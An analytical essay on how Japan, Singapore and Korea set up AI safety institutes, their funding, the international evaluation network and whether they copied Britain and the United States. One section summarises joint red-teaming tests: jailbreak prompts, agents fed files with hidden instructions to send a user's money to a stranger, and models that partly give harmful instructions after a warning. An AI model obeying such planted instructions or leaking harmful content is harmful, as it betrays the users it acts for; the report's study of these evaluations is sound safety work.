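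Neither Japan nor Singapore has put its institute in a statute. Japan was still working on a provision for J-AISI in late 2026, and Singapore has no general AI law that could include one. Korea has this advantage partly because its parliament happened to be finishing an AI law just as the institute opened.

Article 12 has a modest practical effect. The institute opened without it, as J-AISI had opened without a law in Japan, and the article neither took the institute out of ETRI nor made it a separate legal body. It does make the institute harder to abolish quietly. A minister who closed it would have to explain why nobody was carrying out an article of the law. This protection was useful at the time, because parliament had impeached Yoon, who had pledged the institute, twelve days before passing the law. He lost office in April 2025, and the institute carried on under the same director.

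If Stimson's wording closely reflects the law, the minister may establish, designate or operate an institute, and so could presumably move it out of ETRI or give the title to another body without going back to parliament. Japan has less freedom to do this because IPA has its own statute.

Parliament amended the Basic Act shortly before it took effect. Digital Today reported that the changes included a legal basis for a body called an "AI institute". The amended law has new articles on AI research institutes, including one on institutes that secure AI technology for the country. These articles are in the part of the law on developing the industry and do not concern the safety institute, despite the similar name.

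Members of the National Assembly introduced nine more bills to amend the law between 22 June and 3 August 2026, according to 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. One would let the state designate and manage high-risk models that threaten national security or public safety. Another would require companies to limit in advance what their AI agents are allowed to do. The rest deal with matters such as training data, labels on AI-generated content and the use of AI to manage workers. None of the bills that 안 describes would change the institute's status or move it. The bill on high-risk models could still affect it considerably, because someone would have to judge which models were dangerous enough to designate, and the institute already classifies AI risks.

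### Two years of work

The fullest account of the institute's work up to the end of 2026 is Kim's interview with ZDNet Korea, *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"* (김동원, 2026), which he gave eight days before the institute's second anniversary. Directors naturally present their record well on such occasions, but Kim was also fairly direct about what the institute could not do.

Kim regarded the institute's ability to examine AI systems for risks before deployment as its main achievement. It had evaluated the safety of models in the government's programme to develop Korean foundation models (large general-purpose models on which others build products). It had also helped assess AI before Kakao and the National Assembly started using it, and had worked with Singapore's institute on testing agents. Like Singapore's testers, Kim warned that results can depend on language, so a product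 that scores well abroad may behave differently in Korea.

The first two of these show where the institute can get access. The government pays for the Korean foundation models and can ask for tests in return, and Kakao is a member of the consortium. Foreign developers are under no such pressure. Kim said that access to models before release was still an unsolved problem, and that companies do not invite the institute in just because it wants to evaluate something. He thought Korea would need diplomacy and law, as well as better evaluation skills, to get access. The British, Japanese and Singaporean institutes have the same difficulty, so it has little to do with ETRI.

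Testing now takes more computing power. Kim explained that a list of set questions no longer reveals much about an agent, so evaluators have to watch it use tools and finish tasks in a simulated environment. Earlier tests of hacking ability, for example, gave the system single security puzzles, but now it has to find a weakness, break in and reach a target. These runs are long and need repeating, which adds to the computing power required.

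The institute has asked the government for a testing facility cut off from outside networks, so that an accident during a test could not spread to other systems. The facility would contain computers and evaluation tools for Korean companies to share. ETRI has laboratories and staff, but the institute still had to ask the government for the equipment it now needs, as any unit of a public laboratory probably would for something this large.

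Kim does not want the institute to do all the testing. He said that checking whether a model helps people make dangerous chemicals takes different expertise from checking whether it makes teenagers dependent on it. He said private firms should specialise in particular fields while the institute helps them reach an international standard. Singapore had just accredited its first private testing firms for similar reasons.

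The institute has also begun to involve the public. On 12 November 2026 it and the science ministry launched a group of 80 volunteers who report errors and dangerous cases. The institute checks the reports, uses them in its research and passes them on to the companies concerned. It also plans to open a website, perhaps early in 2027, where anyone can report harm from AI and get information or a referral to the right authority. Kim's reason was that agents acting for one person can hurt another who never used AI. He wanted companies to log agents' instructions and actions so that investigators could find out what had gone wrong.

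This work is useful, but it will take time, and some of the institute's output already suggests a small staff with many tasks. In March 2026 it published the official Korean edition of the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, adding cases from consortium members on Korean law and technology. The 2026 edition had already appeared in English by then. Korea AISI's *2025년 국제 인공지능 안전 보고서 한국어 버전 공개* (2026) acknowledges this and promises a translation later.

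### Money, and calls for someone to take charge

Critics in 2026 worried more about funding than about ETRI. On 6 October Lee Ju-hee, a Democratic Party member of the National Assembly's science committee, published figures from the science ministry's proposed 2027 budget. The ministry planned to spend 27.4 billion won (roughly US$20 million), 0.3 per cent of its budget, on AI safety and trust. It planned to spend 224 times as much, 6.149 trillion won, on AI performance and infrastructure (박, 2026, *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*). In 2024, the first year with a safety budget, the ratio was 36 to 1.

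A single purchase of servers with AI chips inflates the ratio a little. It accounts for 3.85 trillion won, more than 60 per cent of the larger sum, and without it the ratio would be about 84 to 1, still more than twice the 2024 figure. Planned spending on safety is 36 per cent higher for 2027 than for 2026, which implies a 2026 budget of about 20 billion won.

None of these sums is the institute's own budget. The ministry's safety heading covers evaluation and red teaming, which the institute does, but also measures against deepfakes and assessments of AI's ethical and social effects, some of which other bodies may carry out. If all of the institute's money comes under this heading, it will have at most 27.4 billion won in 2027, and possibly much less.

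There does not seem to be a public headcount for 2026, so it is unclear whether the institute ever reached its planned 30 staff. The government does not appear to have announced any target beyond that, while Japan was trying to multiply its institute's staff. Nor does the government appear to have announced any plan to take the institute out of ETRI. In his anniversary interview, Kim asked for access to models, a shared testing facility and more private evaluators, but did not call for independence from ETRI.

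Others want a body with more authority. In early December 2026 the news site Pressian interviewed Jeon Chang-bae, chair of the International Association for AI Ethics, for a series on students cheating with AI. Jeon argued that Korea regulates AI less than the United States or China does and needs a "control tower" for AI safety (박상혁 2026, *한국, 미국·중국보다 AI 규제 안해…안전 고민하는 컨트롤타워 세워야*). The term is common in Korea for a body that directs the rest of the government on a subject. The institute could advise such a body but could hardly serve as one, because it is a unit of a public laboratory and has no power over companies or ministries.

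## Did joining the international network require an institute?

Korea became a founding member of the international network in September 2024, two months before its institute opened and before the government had appointed a director. So a country did not need a working institute to join. But earlier that year, governments may have expected that they would need one, and acted on that. The founding texts and the list of members help to test both points.

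### What the founding texts asked for

On 21 May 2024, at the Seoul summit, the leaders of Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union agreed a declaration with a short annex. The annex, the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024), is the network's founding document. In it, the leaders praised work to create or expand "public and/or government-backed institutions, including AI Safety Institutes" and declared a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners". They set no conditions for joining and did not define a key partner.

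The declaration was broader still. In paragraph 4, the leaders backed "AI safety institutes, research programmes and/or other relevant institutions including supervisory bodies", so even a regulator would have fitted that description.

In a press release that day, the UK government described the plan more narrowly. It wrote that the network would bring together "publicly backed institutions, similar to the UK's AI Safety Institute", and mentioned those in the United States, Japan and Singapore. Singapore didn't announce that the DTC was its institute until the next day, so the UK government presumably knew in advance. A reader in May could reasonably have concluded that a country needed something like the British institute to take part.

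The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Raimondo and U.S. Secretary of State Blinken Announce* (2024), published on 18 September, named ten founding members and invited technical experts from each one's "AI safety institute, or equivalent government-backed scientific office". It did not define "equivalent". Several of the ten had no institute at the time, so officials may well have fitted the wording to the members they had already chosen.

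The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024, with the United States as its first chair. In its *Mission Statement* (2024), the members described themselves as "AI safety institutes and government mandated offices that facilitate AI safety and evaluation". None of these texts, from May to November, required a country to have a body with a particular name, legal status or parent ministry.

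### Who got in

The membership list is better evidence than the wording, because it records which countries the organisers accepted in practice.

| | Signed the Seoul annex | Named institute when the network first met | Founding member |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| United States | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Japan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Singapore | Yes | Yes, by designation | Yes |
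| Canada | Yes | Yes, launched that month | Yes |
| Korea | Yes | Director appointed, but not yet open | Yes |
| France | Yes | No, created one in early 2025 | Yes |
| Australia | Yes | No | Yes |
| European Union | Yes | No, took part through its AI Office | Yes |
| Kenya | No | Apparently not | Yes |
| Germany | Yes | No | No |
| Italy | Yes | No | No |

Half of the founding members had a working institute by that name when the network met, and Korea's opened six days later.

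The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, noted in 2024 that the EU already had an AI Office with a safety unit. The network's other members accepted the office even though it is also a regulator.

Australia is a clearer test because it had neither an institute nor an office like the EU's. It contributed to the network's tests through existing researchers, including those at Data61, part of the national science agency CSIRO, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Japan, Singapore and Korea could have done the same with researchers at NII, IMDA and ETRI.

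Kenya had not signed the annex. The next day, it and more than 20 other countries had signed only a broader text, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). Germany and Italy, which had signed the annex, were potential members until the September announcement, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) by CSIS, another American think tank. Kenya took what CSIS called the final place at that stage.

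Joining did not require an institute, since Australia and Kenya became members without one. The lack of an institute therefore doesn't explain why Germany and Italy are not members. EU representation alone doesn't explain it either, because France is in the EU and has its own seat. The two countries may not have asked to join. The mission statement refers to countries "at all stages of development", which would help to explain why the organisers wanted Kenya, the only African member. There seems to be no official explanation of how members were chosen, and membership seems to have depended more on invitation and interest than on meeting a standard.

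A named institute did not guarantee a larger role inside the network either. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) uses the published reports on the network's three joint tests to record what each member did. Australia ran models in both of the tests for which the reports describe its role. Canada, which had a named institute, translated prompts, graded answers and wrote analyses, but there is no record that it ran a model in any test. The reports may describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's, and Canada may have preferred its role. Still, members' roles seem to have depended more on what their researchers could do and wanted to do than on having a named institute.

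### How far the network explains the three institutes

Japan cannot have created J-AISI in order to join the network, because the institute opened three months before the Seoul summit. A broader international motive does fit, since Kishida had wanted a counterpart to the British and American institutes.

In Singapore the timing fits much better, since the government announced the designation a day after signing the annex. But if Singapore made the designation in order to join, it did more than it had to. IMDA was a government body with two years' experience of building tests for AI, and would surely have passed as an "equivalent" office. However, that word appeared only in September. In May officials had the British description to go by, and designating the DTC was an easy way to make sure Singapore qualified.

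Korea's case is harder to interpret because it hosted the summit. Yoon promised an institute on the same day he and the other leaders endorsed the network, and it would have been awkward for the host to launch a network of institutes without planning one. The San Francisco meeting may also have influenced the timetable. The government announced Kim Myuhng-joo's appointment eight days before the meeting began, in time for the new director to attend.

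A named institute helped in one practical way, by giving other governments an obvious person to deal with. When the network's directors met in Vancouver in July 2025, Akiko Murakami attended for Japan, Kim Myuhng-joo for Korea and Lam Kwok Yan for Singapore, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Because Singapore had designated an institute, it could send a scientist with the title of director instead of an IMDA official.

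The network accepted institutes with very different hosts, as well as Australian government scientists and a European regulator. Joining therefore gave a country no reason to found a new agency or to prefer one existing body over another as host.

### What members gained from the joint tests

The network's main technical work so far is three joint tests, whose purpose was to improve testing methods rather than to rank models.

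| Published | Models tested | Languages | Leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | 14 in one part | United States, Britain, Singapore |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in the language part | Ten | Singapore and Japan (languages), Britain (cybersecurity) |
| July 2025 | Two unnamed models acting as agents, in the leaks and fraud part | Nine | Singapore (leaks and fraud), Britain (cybersecurity) |

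The members finished the 2024 pilot test before the San Francisco meeting. It covered general academic knowledge, performance in several languages, and whether the model made things up when it should have answered only from a given text. According to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*, the fact sheet for the meeting, small differences in method could change the results. Korea AISI concluded that multilingual testing was feasible but that the institutes had to agree on their methods. The American institute, which ran the multilingual part, found that the model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili.

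*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the February 2025 test. The members translated more than 6,000 prompts from English into nine other languages, including Japanese, Korean, Malay, Farsi and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, other crime, breaches of intellectual property, and jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's safeguards. Singapore ran them on both models using its Moonshot toolkit. Another AI model graded each answer as acceptable or not, and speakers of each language then checked the grades.

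Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, though within about 10 to 15 per cent of the English result. They were weakest against jailbreaks and strongest on intellectual property. In Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili, the models sometimes opened with a warning but then gave part of the harmful instructions. A check for refusals could easily miss these answers because they begin like refusals.

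Most results came from a single run of each prompt, few people checked each language, and some translations were poor, so the differences between languages are rough estimates. Vij and colleagues called the findings indicative.

Japan's part in this test suited an institute that did not do its own research. J-AISI translated prompts, checked the Japanese answers and repeated the Japanese tests on a separate set-up to see whether that changed the results. Some of the prompts came from AnswerCarefully, a data set built by NII, but it made little difference to the network who had built it. This is probably the data set whose use Japan's Cabinet Office criticised in 2026.

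Japan also learned that the automatic grader disagreed with human checkers in 18.9 per cent of cases in Japanese, the highest rate of the ten languages, according to Adan and colleagues. This was useful at home because a Japanese company that relied on an automatic grader could misjudge its own product. The rate does not show whether the grader or the checkers were right, since the Japanese checkers may have been stricter than the others.

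The July 2025 test moved from chatbots to agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore gave two models 156 tasks in each language, with simulated tools such as email and file search. Some tasks were openly criminal. Others were innocent, but a file or web page that the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction, for instance to send the user's money to a stranger. Tasks in a third group were innocent but easy to handle carelessly, such as posting a batch of messages when one contained a password.

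The larger model passed about 46 per cent of the tasks on average and the smaller one about 23 per cent. A model failed if it did harm, but also if it refused a harmless request or, in the third group, could not work the tools. In English, agents were unable to carry out about 30 per cent of the harmless tasks. The pass rate therefore mixes harm with incompetence, and a more capable agent might fail fewer tasks through incompetence but more by doing harm.

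Automatic grading was also less reliable for agents than for chatbots. The two grading models disagreed with the human checkers in 15 to 41 per cent of cases, depending on the grader and the language, and were usually more lenient. In one task the agent had to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, and the graders classed the request as harmless.

Korea did more in this test than in the previous one, when it had translated and checked. It varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, and found no significant effect on safety. It also tested models of different sizes. Larger ones generally passed more often, but the larger version of one model did worse on fraud than the smaller one. Seah and colleagues could not explain this exception and suspected that the graders might have mislabelled some failures.

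Adan and colleagues argue that more countries share the work of joint testing than share control over it. In every test, the countries in charge also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results, while others supplied languages and tasks. Kenya, for example, wrote ten tasks on phishing and other fraud for the July test, but Singapore ran them, and the scoring followed Singapore's method.

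Singapore had created no new organisation, yet it was the only one of the three countries to lead in all three joint tests. Japan led in one and then went back to translating and checking, while Korea led in none but ended up running its own experiments. The joint tests do not suggest that a more elaborate institute had more influence. Singapore's advantage was probably Moonshot, which IMDA had already built.

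At the network's San Francisco meeting, a week before the Korean institute opened, Korea pledged $1.8 million a year for four years for research on detecting AI-generated content and limiting its harms. The money was to go through its "AISI program". Korea's total of $7.2 million was nearly twice the $3.8 million that the United States promised. The figure given for all the pledges, "more than $11 million", seems to count only one year of Korea's.

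### Agreements between pairs of countries

Members also made agreements directly with each other, even before the network existed. In April 2024 the EU's AI Office and the American institute agreed to develop testing tools together, as the Atlantic Council noted. The AI Office was a regulator, so a government did not need an AI safety institute to make such an agreement either.

Singapore's late-2024 agreements with Britain and the EU were between governments, presumably because the DTC, a university centre, cannot commit the state. In October 2025 the United States signed separate technology memoranda with Japan and Korea, also between governments. These included cooperation that the American centre, CAISI, would carry out with each country's institute.

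A named institute is probably more useful in these agreements than in the network. Officials drafting an agreement need to state who will do the work, and "the Korean AI Safety Institute" is easier to write than a list of laboratories. This is true whether the institute is an independent agency or part of another organisation.

### The new name and the present work

The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. One of J-AISI's slides dates the change to February 2026, about two months too late. *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, a UK government release of 9 December 2025, reports that members confirmed the new name at a meeting in San Diego the week before and that Britain had become the network's coordinator. *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* (Hersey and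 Yoo, 2025) had reported both changes a day earlier.

The February date probably comes from the network's next publication, a list of agreed practices for testing AI. Members issued it on 13 February 2026, shortly before they were due to meet again at a summit in India, and J-AISI may have dated the new name from then.

The United States chaired the network at the start and has since dropped "safety" from its own institute's name. It stayed in the network and hosted the San Diego meeting, but took no part in the July 2025 test. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) lists the US aims in the network as promoting innovation, reflecting American values and countering authoritarian influence. It describes the members simply as "government bodies", so under the network's new name there is even less reason to think that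 a member needs an institute.

Since the change, members have concentrated on guidance. The February list, published in the British institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, is fairly general. It recommends, for instance, that testers decide what a test is for before running it and publish enough for others to repeat it. It also recommends testing in different languages and cultures, which Singapore and Japan had worked on in the joint tests.

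In July 2026 the members met in Seoul alongside a machine-learning conference and completed their first full guide. *Best Practice* (NAAIMES, 2026), cited by the initials of the network's new name, is for outside testers who use existing automated tests. It covers choosing a test, getting a model to perform at its best, running the test and finding errors. It advises testers to check automatic grades against human judgement on a sample of answers, which the joint tests had shown to be necessary.

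The guide leaves out most of the harder kinds of testing, including red teaming, tests of agents, and studies of whether AI makes people better at dangerous tasks. It also doesn't cover how to interpret results. The members plan to write about agents next. Adan and colleagues searched up to October 2026 and found that the members had published no joint tests since July 2025.

All ten founding members still belonged to the network in July 2026, and Singapore's institute was the most active of the three Asian ones. The February list had left open how to test a whole AI product and not only the model inside it, and Singapore's institute wrote the paper on that question, according to the British AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Singapore's paper recommends realistic test conditions and a mix of fixed rules, AI graders and human checkers.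 The other two papers that the British AISI lists came from Canada and France.

The July meeting was in Seoul, but so was the conference, so the location is weak evidence that Korea had a leading role. J-AISI has the least recorded activity since the change of name. It may have contributed to the guide, which credits the members collectively, but the British account of the meeting mentions no Japanese paper. J-AISI was also still short of staff, which may have left it little time for the network.

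## How far the three copied Britain and the United States

Japan, Singapore and Korea all used a name that Britain had introduced in October 2023, and Kishida announced Japan's institute only eight weeks after Sunak announced the British one. The international network did not require any of this, so emulation seems the most likely explanation. It is hard to prove, because a government could end up with the same institute by copying a country it admires or by weighing the arguments itself.

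### Why organisations grow alike

*The iron cage revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 2000, a reprint of a 1983 article) describes three ways in which organisations in the same field come to resemble each other. An organisation may give in to pressure from a government or funder it depends on (coercive), its professional staff may bring in ideas they share with colleagues elsewhere (normative), or it may be unsure what to do and copy another organisation that seems to be succeeding (mimetic). DiMaggio and Powell expected vague goals and poorly understood technology to encourage copying, and AI safety in 2023 had both.

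Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organisations gain legitimacy and money by adopting offices, titles and procedures that everyone regards as proper, whether or not these help with the work. For example, a company may employ economists because their analyses reassure investors, even if nobody reads them.

Meyer and Rowan argued that when a new kind of work becomes respectable, new organisations appear to do it and existing ones add units for it, so they would have expected some AI safety institutes to be housed inside existing bodies. They also wrote that "affixing the right labels to activities can change them into valuable services." The result is often a gap between an organisation's official structure and its daily work, which the organisation protects by avoiding close inspection. They expected this mainly where results are hard to judge, as in schools,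 and there is no agreed way to measure what an AI safety institute achieves either.

Later scholars applied these ideas to whole countries. Beckert (2010), in *Institutional Isomorphism Revisited*, describes the "world society" approach, in which governments everywhere adopt the same institutions because these have come to seem the normal way to deal with a problem. Beckert also says DiMaggio and Powell never meant to claim that convergence matters more than divergence, so a few differences between institutes would not refute them.

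Political scientists have tried to distinguish copying from other kinds of policy diffusion, in which one government's choice makes the same choice more likely elsewhere. Frank Dobbin, Beth Simmons and Geoffrey Garrett reviewed the research in 2007 and found four competing explanations. Governments may learn from other countries' results, compete with them for trade and investment, give in to pressure from powerful states or lenders, or emulate other countries by adopting norms that experts and international bodies spread.

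In 2008 Craig Volden and Charles Shipan tested a similar list on anti-smoking rules in the 675 largest American cities. They defined learning as looking at a policy and its effects, and imitation as looking at another city and trying to resemble it. They found signs of learning, competition, coercion and imitation, and the effect of imitation faded soonest.

### What copying should leave behind

A government copying Britain or the United States would probably borrow the name, act soon after them and mention them when explaining its decision. Its institute would probably also resemble the original more in appearance than in how it worked.

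The claim that a country copied would be weaker if its work began before the British institute existed, if officials examined results before they decided, or if they departed from the model for their own reasons.

Timing alone is weak evidence of copying. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers (2026)*, a study of the public lists in which governments record the AI systems they use, treats clusters in time and place as consistent with policies spreading between governments, but not as a test of any one way they spread. Governments can also act at the same time because they are reacting to the same event. Japan, Singapore and Korea all attended the British summit of November 2023, and Araujo and colleagues note that countries used that summit and the next one to announce news about their institutes, so the summit dates may explain some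 of the clustering.

### Names, dates and reasons

Japan borrowed the name most literally. In its institute's official Japanese name, AIセーフティ・インスティテュート, the English words "safety institute" are written in the script used for foreign words. Japanese has ordinary words for both, and the ruling party had used the one for safety in its December 2023 proposal. Japan may also have had a practical reason, since the usual word for such an institute means a research institute, and J-AISI was not meant to be one. Korea translated the name and used its ordinary word for a research institute, which suited a unit of ETRI. Singapore kept the name Digital Trust Centre and added the title of AI safety institute.

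None of the three renamed its institute when Britain and the United States renamed theirs in 2025. Japanese officials knew about both changes, and Japan's Cabinet Office devoted a slide to them in April 2026, but J-AISI kept "safety" in its name. Imitation may have faded, as it did among the American cities, but it is equally possible that nobody wanted the trouble of a new name.

The dates make it very unlikely that any of the three governments based its decision on the British institute's test results, unless the British shared them privately. The institute published its first substantial results on 20 May 2024, five months after Kishida's announcement. Yoon made his pledge the next day, and Singapore designated the DTC the day after that. But the British had also explained at length why states should test AI systems themselves, and somebody in Tokyo or Seoul may have been convinced by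 that argument without waiting for results. This would fall somewhere between learning and emulation.

Japan also relied most on the British and American examples to justify its institute. Kishida pointed to both countries when he announced it, as did the papers published at its launch. On the same day in December 2025, the ruling party asked the government to use the British institute as its benchmark and Takaichi asked for 200 staff "as in Britain". The Hiroshima AI Process gave Japan a reason of its own, but Kishida did not rely on it in his announcement.

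Korea's official reasons were more mixed. The science minister talked about public anxiety, standards and cooperation with other institutes. He was speaking at a summit that Korea was hosting jointly with Britain, and that setting probably mattered more than anything he said. In Singapore, Teo defended the government's approach mainly by arguing that nobody yet knew which safeguards worked. That is an argument about research, and it would have made sense even if Britain had not set up an institute.

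Singapore's work also came before the "AI safety institute" label. The DTC opened in 2022, 17 months before the British summit, and IMDA released AI Verify shortly before the DTC opened. The British institute did not exist until 2023, so Singapore can hardly have copied more than the title.

There is better evidence of learning after the governments had committed to having institutes. Korean officials visited Britain, the United States and Japan and compared their institutes before deciding what their own would do. Korea's consortium of 24 companies, universities and research bodies looks like a small version of the American one. A survey of American AI policy by the Japan AI Safety Institute (2024) describes the American consortium as a way to bring together developers, users, academics, researchers and civil society groups, with five working groups. The institute published the survey three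 months after opening, too late to influence the decision to create it but early enough to influence its work. Japan did not copy the consortium in 2024, and its formal partners that year were all public bodies.

There is no sign that any foreign government pressured the three, so coercion does not explain the similarities. Competition may have played some part in Korea, which wanted its institute to be a hub for the Asia-Pacific region after Japan had opened an institute and Singapore had named one. Professional contacts were also close. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Overview of the AI Safety Institute (AISI)* (2024) records that J-AISI took part in a panel with the American and British directors at Stanford University on 16 April 2024. Its staff attended a workshop of the Global Partnership on AI in Paris the following month. Kim Myuhng-joo belonged to the same partnership, and IMDA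 had worked with it since 2022. These contacts cannot explain Japan's decision, which came earlier, but they may help explain why the institutes later took up similar subjects.

### Did they do the same work?

If the three had copied only the form, their work should look thin beside the British and American institutes' work.

| Institute | Main work in its first year or so | Tests of leading models before release |
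|---|---|---|
| Britain | Tests of hacking, chemistry and biology skills, and of safeguards; free testing software called Inspect | Yes, for example Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| United States | Draft guidance on misuse; a consortium of more than 200 members | Agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI from August 2024 |
| Japan | Two guides, comparisons of guidelines, surveys | None |
| Singapore | Red teaming for cultural bias; joint tests in several languages | None |
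| Korea | A scheme for classifying risks; joint tests with other institutes | None, though it later tested models in a Korean government programme |

The Asian institutes therefore began with guides, research and cooperation, and did not do the work that Britain founded its institute to do. Araujo and colleagues described a pipeline in which they expected Britain and the United States to be "upstream", inventing tests and benchmarks. They expected Japan to be "downstream", using tests built by others, because it had said it would do no research and development of its own. They thought the EU and Canada might also end up downstream, for lack of money, specialists and access to the big AI companies.

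The same comparison shows that the imitators were not the only institutes that had done less than their names implied. In October 2024 Araujo and colleagues found that only Britain had published significant work on concrete evaluations. The American institute had the most detailed plans, and there were signs that it had started, but it had not yet published an account of its tests. Even the British institute's access was in doubt, because journalists had reported that companies were not cooperating, though the institute denied this. By a strict standard, then, the American institute also had more form than function at the time.

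Araujo and colleagues put Japan with Britain and the United States in a "first wave" of institutes. They define these as technical bodies inside government that have a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no power to regulate. They judge that the British process leading up to the November 2023 summit heavily influenced all three institutes. They say Singapore had "repurposed" an existing body along first-wave lines, but they had too little information to tell whether it had become a similar institute. Korea's institute had not opened when they wrote.

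This classification works as a description but is weaker evidence of copying. It sorts institutes by mandate and status, which governments can borrow most easily, and the same study shows how different the institutes' daily work was. Its judgement about British influence rests mainly on the order of events and on the features the institutes share. The "first wave" label also slightly overstates J-AISI's role. Araujo and colleagues write that J-AISI created Japan's AI Guidelines for Business, but two ministries did. Meyer and Rowan would have recognised this effect, in which outsiders tend to credit a body that has the right name with the work done around it.

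In April 2026 Japan's Cabinet Office grouped the world's institutes differently, into three types. In Britain and the United States, the government builds its own ability to test models. In the EU, with France as the example, government works through law and market rules. It put Singapore, Canada and Korea together as countries that rely on open-source tools and the research community. Japan was to take the best of all three. Government and industry would build benchmarks together, and the government would be able to run the tests itself.

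The plan was to pick the best parts of several types of institute, but the slide gives no evidence of how well each type had worked, so officials were comparing descriptions rather than results. The grouping also understates the work of Korea, which by late 2026 was testing AI models for the government and had asked for a secure facility to do more. No later study seems to have tested why the institutes resemble each other. Research since 2024, such as Adan and colleagues' study of the joint tests, is mostly about what the institutes do.

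The Asian institutes' adoption of the form looks partly ceremonial, as Meyer and Rowan might suspect. The DTC matched older projects to its new goals, some of them only loosely, and J-AISI presented 20 of its partners' projects as one programme. But J-AISI also stated on its slides that it was "not an R&D organization", which it would hardly have done if it wanted to pass for the British institute. Organisations that adopt a form for show usually avoid inspection, whereas in 2026 the Japanese government published a list of what J-AISI could not do, having already set aside extra money for it. The institutes may have copied the form first and developed the function later.

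### The comparison with the American framework

Japan's comparison of its AI guidelines with an American framework could be a sign of imitation or of something much more practical.

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework gives voluntary advice to organisations that develop or use AI, under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Japan's ministries were writing their own AI Guidelines for Business, and in January 2024, a month before J-AISI opened, officials began comparing the two documents in what NIST calls a crosswalk.

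Japan and the United States produced two documents comparing their AI guidance. NIST's *Crosswalk 1*, from April 2024, compares terminology by setting NIST's characteristics of trustworthy AI, such as validity and reliability, beside the common principles in the Japanese guidelines. *Crosswalk 2*, from September, compares the ideas themselves across 39 topics from the handbook that accompanies the American framework. For each topic, it lists the relevant parts of that framework, the sections of the Japanese guidelines that Japan thought covered the same material, and any differences.

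On 33 topics the note reads "No differences noted", which the document warns does not mean that there are none. The other six are more informative:

- Both texts treat deliberate attacks on AI systems as a risk, but only NIST stresses red teaming as a response.
- NIST wants organisations to plan how to shut down an AI system safely, while the Japanese guidelines concentrate on what to tell people after a service ends.
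- Both want monitoring after release, but only the Japanese guidelines suggest incentives for reporting problems.
- NIST puts more weight on people from different disciplines taking part, on regular monitoring for drift (a gradual change in how a system performs), and on a wider range of problems with models that somebody else trained.

It is easy to argue that Japan imitated the United States. The topics are American, so Japan was fitting its work into American categories. J-AISI also translated the whole framework and built its two guides on the comparison, and Araujo and colleagues write that Japan had adjusted its guidelines to fit the framework. J-AISI published a guide to red teaming one week after the second crosswalk recorded that the Japanese guidelines had little on the subject, but it had planned the guide since February, so the timing is weaker evidence of imitation than it seems.

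The practical reason is that a company selling in both countries wants to know whether work done for one set of guidelines will count under the other. The same question arose with the guidelines of other countries and standards bodies. According to slides from June 2024 published by Japan's Cabinet Office, Japan could use the American framework as a reference point for checking its guidelines against those of other countries, because NIST had already compared the framework with several of them. Officials would need 28 documents to compare every pair among eight frameworks, but only seven to compare the American framework with each of the others.

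The shortcut is less exact than a direct comparison because Japan's and Singapore's guidelines might both match the same American item but cover different parts of it.

Singapore had done the same thing earlier, when IMDA and NIST published a crosswalk between AI Verify and the American framework on 13 October 2023, thirteen days before Sunak announced the British institute. *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore’s AI Verify Testing Framework*, a guide by the Future of Privacy Forum, an American think tank, gives the aim as cutting the cost to industry of meeting several sets of requirements. IMDA had released AI Verify eight months before NIST finished its framework, so it cannot have copied the final version. NIST had also made crosswalks with the OECD's recommendation on AI, the EU's proposed AI Act and an international standard, so a crosswalk alone is weak evidence that one side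 copied the other.

Practical compatibility is therefore a better explanation than a wish to resemble the United States. Japan could have rewritten its guidelines to remove the six differences, but it published the differences and left its text unchanged. American influence still decided which framework everyone else used as the reference, but this has as much to do with the size of the American market and NIST's head start as with admiration. The comparison also shows that Japan could work closely with NIST before it had an institute, since the institute took over a project already under way.

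### Why having a host does not settle it

The evidence so far concerns whether the three governments copied the idea of having an institute. The choice of host may not be a further clue, because that would mean assuming that a government which copied would have founded a proper agency, while one short of money would have made do with a unit in an old one.

The British and American institutes were also housed inside existing bodies, the American one in an agency of the Department of Commerce. A Japanese official would have proposed a unit in an agency under the economic ministry either to copy the American institute or only to save money, so Japan's choice of host does not show which was the motive.

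A government's choice to house its institute inside an existing body does little to distinguish copying from saving money if both motives make that choice about equally likely. If, hypothetically, a government with either motive would make it nine times out of ten, observing the choice leaves the odds between the motives unchanged. Creating a new legal body would have been evidence against both explanations, but none of the three governments did so.

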